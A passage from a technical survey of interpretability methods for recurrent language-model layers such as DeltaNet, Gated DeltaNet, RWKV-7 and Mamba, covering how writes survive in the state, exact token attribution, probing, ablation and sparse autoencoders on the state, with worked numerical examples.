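| Gated DeltaProduct | 1000 / 1000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Nonlinear network (tanh) | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |

Gated DeltaNet needs two layers for the last two tasks because their inputs include rotations, which one reflection per token cannot produce. Surprisingly, a single layer of the signed version of Mamba tracks permutations of three objects up to length 100, even though its transitions are diagonal and commute. By the argument about the average, the layer cannot represent each permutation by one exact vector, so success at a moderate length does not prove that a layer composes permutations through its transitions. These results are the best from a search over settings with three seeds each, so a typical run may do worse.

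The failures fit the theorem. Chung and colleagues measured the typical distance between a state and the average state for its permutation, then divided it by the smallest distance between two such averages. At the length where a model dropped below 90%, the median ratio was 0.97, so states were typically about as far from their own average as the two closest averages were from each other. The point at which the ratio first passed 0.5 predicted the length of failure, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Errors matter less for parity, because an error that changes sign at every step does not have to grow.

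### What a tracking head holds

A list of separate modes and their decay rates does not accurately describe a head that composes permutations. For three objects, the keys for the three possible exchanges overlap one another, so the plane they span cannot be divided into independent parts. The only direction orthogonal to all three keys is $(1,1,1)$. It is a mode with eigenvalue 1 at every token, but it holds only the sum of the stored values, which no exchange changes. All the information about how the objects are arranged lies in the plane, where no direction is an eigenvector of all three exchanges.

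The decay rates are also uninformative, because nothing decays. After one exchange, the transport product has eigenvalues 1, 1 and $-1$. After two different exchanges, it has 1 and a complex pair for a 120-degree rotation. After a third, it has 1, 1 and $-1$ again.

The natural description is the permutation produced by applying the exchanges so far in order. There are six possible permutations for three objects and 120 for five. Rotating all the keys and queries together does not change this description.

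A model can have moving eigenvectors without having such a head. The two clear cases, in the DeltaProduct model and in the model trained on Python transcripts, come from training on permutations. Grazzi and colleagues found that DeltaNet language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with the extended range and predicted code and mathematics somewhat better. Other language tasks hardly changed, and they did not show that tracking heads caused the improvement. In a standard DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet, where write strengths stay below 1, a head cannot compose exchanges without loss. Its moving eigenvectors more likely come from replacing old values at new addresses.

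## How to interpret the state without fixed modes

Even a head that only replaces old values at new addresses has no fixed modes to label. But its recurrence is still linear, and anyone who runs the model can record every key, gate and transition. Methods that use these recorded quantities remain valid, but methods that assume a fixed key direction evolves independently do not.

### From decay times to the survival of a write

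As the calculation for Kimi Delta Attention showed, a channel's gate does not determine how long its content lasts. Take a DeltaNet head with two key channels and no decay. If only the gates mattered, both channels would keep their content forever. A token writes the value $v$ at the key $(1,0)$. The next token has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and write strength 1, and its transition changes the address of $v$ to $(0.36, -0.48)$. A third token with the key $(1,0)$ and write strength 1 then clears the first channel, which changes the address to $(0, -0.48)$. The first channel now holds none of $v$, and a query at $(0,1)$ returns $-0.48\,v$ even though no token wrote $v$ there.

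A researcher can follow the write instead of the channel. Token $s$ adds $\beta_s k_s v_s^{\top}$ to the state, and by token $t$ the transitions have turned this into

$$\beta_s\, p\, v_s^{\top}, \qquad p = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, k_s .$$

The transitions act only on the key, so the value $v_s$ does not change. The length of $p$ shows how much of the write remains, and its direction is the key under which the value is now stored. Updating $p$ takes little compute. In DeltaNet, each new token with key $k$ only requires subtracting $\beta\,(k \cdot p)\,k$ from $p$.

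How much of $p$ survives depends heavily on how many dimensions the keys occupy. Without decay and with write strengths of ½, an average of 68% of $p$ remains along the original key after 100 writes with independent random keys in 128 dimensions. If all the keys are spread evenly over 16 dimensions, the average is 4%. Trained keys are not random, but Song and Chen's estimate of 12 to 16 effective dimensions suggests that 4% may be the better guide.

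Liu and colleagues separate the two causes of loss in Gated DeltaNet. Over $\ell$ tokens, the decay rate of the direction with the $r$-th singular value is

$$\gamma_r = -\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_t \log \alpha_t \;-\; \frac{1}{\ell}\log \sigma_r(R),$$

where $R$ is the transport product without the decay factors. The first term is the same for every direction in a head, and the second depends on the keys. The survival of a particular write lies between the smallest and largest singular values of the complete product, depending on how its key lies relative to the surviving directions. The results in the 32K-token setting resembled those at 8K: rescaling the decay gate raised the share of the planted sentence's key in these directions from 9.6% to 18.2%, and the retrieval score from 10.1 to 30.5.

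The effect of a surviving write also depends on its size relative to everything else that the same query returns, rather than its absolute size, because these layers normalize each head's output after the read. Peng and colleagues use this normalization in a proof about RWKV-7, where the whole state halves at every token without changing the later computation. Even a write that survives in full does not affect the output if no later query overlaps with $p$.

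### Tracing an output to tokens

An exact division of the output among modes requires fixed modes, but an exact division among tokens does not. Rochau gives the state as a sum of writes, each multiplied by its transport product. Applying the query to this sum gives

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad w_{t,s} = \beta_s\, q_t^{\top} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, k_s ,$$

for a state that starts empty. If it does not, the initial state adds one more term. *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) writes RWKV-7's output in a similar form, with an extra term that passes the current token's value directly to the output.

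Take three DeltaNet tokens with a single value channel and a read at $q = (0,1)$ just after the third.

| Token | Key | Write strength | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 10 | −0.24 | −2.4 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | ½ | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The output is 0.1. The key of token 1 is orthogonal to the query, so without the other tokens its weight would be zero. Token 2's erasure turns this key into $(0.36, -0.48)$, and token 3 halves the second entry, which gives the weight $-0.24$. Unlike the weights in softmax attention, these weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

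If we delete token 2 and leave the other keys, values and write strengths as they are, the weight of token 1 becomes 0. The weight of token 3 stays at 0.5 because it depends only on what comes after token 3. The output rises to 1.0. Subtracting token 2's contribution of 1.5 from the original output gives $-1.4$, which is wrong because deleting the token removes its erasure as well as its write. The output would be $-1.4$ if we set token 2's value to zero but kept its erasure.

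Another exact way to divide the same output is to credit each token with the whole correction it makes to the memory, $\beta_s(v_s - r_s)$, where $r_s$ is the value stored at its key before the write. The value at token 2's key is 8, and token 2 replaces it with 5, so its correction is $-3$. The query overlaps with that key by 0.6, so token 2 now contributes $-1.8$. The value at token 3's key is $-1.8$, and token 3 makes a correction of 1.9. Token 1 contributes nothing, so the total is again 0.1.

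Token 2 therefore contributes 1.5 by one method and $-1.8$ by the other, while its actual effect, measured by deletion, is $-0.9$. The weights $w_{t,s}$ show which tokens' values make up the output, and the corrections show which tokens changed the memory. Neither predicts the effect of deleting token 2, because later corrections depend on what is already in the memory and would be different if token 2 were absent.

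One can compute the weights without multiplying out the matrices by starting with $g = q_t$ and moving backward through the text. At each token $s$, the weight is $\beta_s\,(g \cdot k_s)$, and one then replaces $g$ with $A_s^{\top} g$. In the example, $g$ goes from $(0,1)$ to $(0, 0.5)$ and then to $(-0.24, 0.32)$. These three values of $g$ give the three weights in the table.

The same approach works for whole passages. *HLA* (2026) describes the effect of a chunk of text on a Gated DeltaNet memory as one matrix $A_j$, which transforms the earlier memory, and one added term $B_j$. A researcher can first divide the state among chunks and then examine the tokens of an important chunk. But the order of the chunks matters. Starting from an empty state, reading passage X and then Y gives $A_Y B_X + B_Y$, while reading Y first gives $A_X B_Y + B_X$.

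This problem arises in *Glance* (2026), a system that uses a 9-billion-parameter hybrid model to select relevant passages. It cannot assemble memories of separately processed passages in an arbitrary order. Its main pipeline reprocesses the selected passages, about 1,500 tokens in all.

### DeltaTrace: attribution through a whole model

The weights $w_{t,s}$ hold the keys, queries and gates fixed. In a language model with many layers, replacing an early word also changes these quantities at later tokens, because each layer computes them from the output of the layers below. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes these changes.

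DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same response, first with the original prompt and then with chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. It divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. Ordinary gradients would not add up to this difference, because the change is large and several quantities change together. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in the run with replaced tokens and 0.6 in the original run, while the value it multiplies is 1 and then 3. The product differs by 1.6, but the gradient at the original run predicts a difference of 2.4. DeltaTrace instead multiplies each change by the other quantity's average over the two runs. This assigns $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ to the change in the value and $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ to the change in the weight, which add up to 1.6.

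In Gated DeltaNet, the retained memory, the value found at the key, the correction and the final read all involve products whose factors differ between the two runs. For each product, Liang and colleagues take some factors from one run and the rest from the other, then swap the runs and average the two results. The contributions add up exactly to the measured difference, but each token's share depends on this averaging rule and on the choice of replacement marker.

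They tested the method on Qwen3.5-9B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks and compared it with an earlier method, FlashTrace. One measure is how much of the annotated evidence appears among the top-ranked tokens. The other, RISE, is how quickly the response's score falls when tokens are masked starting with the top-ranked ones, and lower values are better. For HotpotQA, the evidence columns give the percentage of questions for which the selection included every supporting fact.

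| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, which combines several facts | 58.3% | 95.8% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Variable assignments, two steps | 67.8% | 94.2% | 0.151 | 0.110 |
| Retrieving eight keys | 10.7% | 14.6% | 0.370 | 0.403 |

DeltaTrace found more of the evidence on all 11 tasks with annotations and had the better RISE score on 9 of 13. Its RISE score was worse on all three tasks that request several keys at once.

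These results are for the whole model, including its attention layers, so they do not show how much of the evidence passed through the recurrent states. DeltaTrace also had the lowest RISE score on 10 of 13 tasks in Qwen3-8B, which has no recurrent layers, so its advantage does not depend on them. The deletion test uses the same replacement marker as DeltaTrace, which may favor it.

### Reading the memory at an address

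One can also read what the memory holds at a chosen key $k$ by computing $S_t^{\top} k$. This works no matter how the eigenvectors have moved, because it uses only the current state.

In a proof about RWKV-7, Peng and colleagues construct a memory that can be read perfectly in this way. A token's position modulo $2n$ selects one of $2n$ channel axes as its key, and the token replaces whatever that axis's row held. Reading at the $i$-th axis returns the last token written there. Each row has a fixed meaning because any two keys are either identical or orthogonal.

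When keys overlap, reading the state returns a mixture of the stored values. In the three-token example, the final state is $(7.6, 0.1)$. Reading at the key of token 1 returns 7.6 instead of 10, and reading at the key of token 2 returns 6.14 instead of 5. Token 3 wrote 2 with a strength of ½, so its key returns 0.1, halfway between 2 and the $-1.8$ stored there before. Cerruti and colleagues describe this interference. It is unavoidable here in general because two numbers cannot satisfy three independent requirements.

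Computing the weights $w_{t,s}$ with the chosen key in place of the query shows how much each token's value contributes to a mixed answer. A large answer that comes mostly from one token's value is good evidence of a stored association. If an equally large answer is the sum of many small contributions, it may only reflect a component that the keys share.

The researcher also has to choose an address that the model uses. RWKV-7 has three, which can all differ. The removal key shows what the layer is about to erase, the replacement key shows what is stored where it is about to write, and the query shows what reaches the output. In layers with a short convolution, a key recorded from a word in isolation may also differ from that word's key in a text.

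A read returns a vector in value space, which still needs decoding. The simplest method multiplies it by the head's output weights and then by the model's output vocabulary weights, ignoring all the layers in between. *WriteSAE* tests the reverse operation in Qwen3.5-0.8B, using these weights to choose a value direction that should make a given word more likely, then writing it into the state at one position. The word's score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16. This kind of decoding may therefore identify words that a value favors without showing how strongly.

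### What a fixed direction can still mean

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, trained to predict some property of the text. In its simplest form, a probe of a matrix-valued state is $a^{\top} S_t u$, where $a$ is a direction in key space and $u$ a direction in value space. One token earlier, the same measurement came from a different key direction:

$$a^{\top} S_t u = (A_t^{\top} a)^{\top} S_{t-1} u + \beta_t\,(a \cdot k_t)(v_t \cdot u).$$

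A probe with a fixed $a$ can therefore be accurate at every token without following any one piece of stored content. The direction $a$ can still have a stable meaning, because the weights that compute keys and queries stay fixed after training. If the model regularly writes a certain kind of information near $a$ and later reads it there, $a$ is a meaningful address even though it is not a mode.

The value direction $u$ is much easier to interpret. The same transition acts on every column of the state separately, so the part of the memory along $u$ never mixes with the parts along orthogonal value directions. This holds whether or not these directions are the stored columns. If a direction in value space represents the language of a text, for example, the transitions can only change the size and sign of this information and the addresses where it is available.

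The recurrence updates the value components independently, but this doesn't show which directions in value space are meaningful, because the recurrence works the same way in every basis of that space. The components also stop being independent when the state is read, where normalization can make the size of one affect the others.

A probe shows that the state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Establishing that requires changing the state and observing the output.

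### Removing a direction once or at every token

In a Mamba-1 channel, clearing one mode leaves the others unchanged, but in DeltaNet the result depends on whether the researcher clears a key direction once or keeps clearing it. Suppose one column of the state is $(5,5)$, and the next two tokens have write strength 1 and keys $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. The table leaves out what these tokens write, which is the same in every row.

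| Edit to the first channel | State after one token | State after two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | (−0.60, 0.80) | (0.17, 0.22) |
| cleared once, before the tokens | (−2.40, 3.20) | (0.67, 0.90) |
| cleared before the tokens and after each one | (0, 3.20) | (0, 2.05) |

If the first channel is cleared once, it refills from the second. Clearing it repeatedly keeps it empty, but the second channel ends up more than nine times as large as in the unedited run, because content arriving from the first channel would normally cancel part of what the second holds.

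Clearing a direction of the state once tests whether its content at that moment matters later, whereas clearing it at every token tests whether the model can work without that direction. Clearing at every token also changes every transition, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that the direction held the missing information. On the value side, a direction cleared once stays empty until another token writes to it, so the only further effect of clearing it at every token is to remove those later writes.

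Replacing the whole state avoids having to choose a direction. *Activation patching* copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which ones change the output. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), a study of transferring memory between models, notes that a Gated DeltaNet layer keeps recent features for its convolution in addition to the matrix $S_t$, and that these features affect both what the next tokens read and what they write. If a researcher patches only the matrix, the next few keys still contain traces of the old text. *Glance* copies the recurrent state, the convolution window and the attention layers' stored keys and values, and can then start any number of continuations from exactly the same point. The same procedure would provide a clean baseline for experiments on the state.

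### Sparse autoencoders trained on the state

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called atoms, and approximates each internal activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers mostly apply it to layer outputs, which are vectors, but *WriteSAE* applies it to the recurrent state. Each of its atoms for Gated DeltaNet is the product of a key direction and a value direction, the same form as a token's write. Young trained a dictionary of 2,048 atoms for each head on states from Qwen3.5-0.8B, using 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens. In the head he studied most closely, only 316 atoms were active on held-out states.

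The main experiment replaces a single write with an atom. At a token where the autoencoder activates that atom, the experiment subtracts the model's own write from the state, adds the atom, and lets the model continue. A good atom should change the model's predictions less than deleting the write does. The atoms did so at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in one head of each of three layers. A random atom of the same strength usually changed the predictions more than deletion did. Deletion here removes the write but keeps the erasure that the token causes, so it differs from deleting the token.

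The high percentage conceals a moderate improvement. In layer 9, the atom reduced the median change in predictions from 1.09 to 0.40, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In layers 1 and 17, it reduced the change by less than a third. The test also gave very different results in other models:

| Layer type | Model | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.4% |
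| Gated DeltaNet | Qwen3.5-4B | 48% |
| DeltaNet without decay | 1.3 billion parameters | 48.3% |
| RWKV-7 | 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 370 million parameters | 88.1% |

Chance would be 50%. Moving eigenvectors do not explain this pattern, since Gated DeltaNet has them in both the successful and the unsuccessful case. Young suggests that the DeltaNet state accumulates so much history that an atom trained on it matches the average write instead of the current one. He points out that in the 4-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the smaller model but still failed the test. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the atoms correspond to individual writes.

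The special form of the atoms was not essential either, since a standard autoencoder, reduced afterwards to its strongest key-value product, did equally well in Qwen3.5-0.8B (91.4% against 91.3%). When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting values, fewer than 1% of the atoms reappeared, although the proportions of the different types were similar. A label for a single atom therefore applies only to one trained dictionary, and it would be premature to regard the atom as a unit of the model's memory.

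#### A formula without the later keys

*WriteSAE* also derives how an added atom should change the score of a later word. Let $a$ be the atom's key direction. The formula multiplies the decay factors since the edit by the overlap $a \cdot q_t$ and by a number that measures how strongly the atom's value favors the word. Inside the layer, the exact factor would instead be

$$q_t^{\top} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1}\, a .$$

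The two agree when $a$ is orthogonal to all later keys. Young assumes that the overlaps are small and reports a median $R^2$ of 0.98 for the main head. However, according to the appendix, Young fitted a scaling factor by least squares for each combination of prompt, atom and word. Such a factor can absorb much of the later keys' effect, so the fit is weak evidence that they do not matter. The same formula did worse than a constant prediction in Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2, with slightly negative values of $R^2$.

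Edits that use the formula can still change what the model writes, but in this experiment they worked only for words that were already fairly plausible. Young inserted value directions at three consecutive positions, each three times as large as the model's own write. Among words that the unmodified model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. Over all four groups of target words, it rose from 8.3% to 25.0% of 1,200 trials. That is 300 successes, which equals the number of trials in the first group, so the edit never succeeded in the other three.

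### The size and rank of RWKV-7's state

We can measure some properties of the state without choosing a direction. Peng and colleagues compared the states of 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-5, RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 models. The entries in RWKV-7's state had a smaller root-mean-square size and lacked the extreme outliers of the earlier versions. This fits the design, since RWKV-7 erases old content that would otherwise accumulate.

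Peng and colleagues also measured the state's *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 if the state is a single key-value product and equals the number of channels if all directions are equally strong. Beyond a context of 32 tokens, RWKV-7 had a lower stable rank than its predecessors, although it performs better. They hypothesize that RWKV-7 compresses information more effectively.

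A low stable rank may mean that the memory holds little, or that one strong component outweighs many weaker ones. For example, a state with one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of only 1.63, although a query could read something from each of the 64 directions. Reading the state at the addresses the model uses would help distinguish these cases, as would removing the strongest component and testing recall again.

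### Comparing Mamba with delta-rule models

Most interpretability work on these models examines layer outputs rather than the recurrent state. For example, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies unusually large activation values in hybrid models and describes the models' internal activation dynamics as poorly understood. Such work can show what a layer passes on at one token but not what it keeps for later, because a state can hold an association that no query reads for thousands of tokens. The published experiments on states discussed here do not include Kimi Linear.

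None of these studies compares the interpretability of Mamba and a delta-rule model under matched conditions. *WriteSAE* comes closest, but the models it compares differ in size and training data, and it uses atoms of a different form for Mamba-2. Bhattacharya's study of Mamba's modes has no counterpart for DeltaNet because the decomposition it uses depends on a diagonal transition, which DeltaNet lacks.

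Matched models exist for other purposes. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) trains DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 with the same embeddings, readout, training procedure and state size to compare their recall. Hatamizadeh and colleagues match parameters and state size in larger language models to compare performance. One could run the same tests on such models by training probes on their states, clearing the directions the probes identify, both once and at every token, and measuring how much other content changes. Mamba's fixed modes should reduce these changes on the key side, but it is unknown whether they also make the stored information easier to identify.
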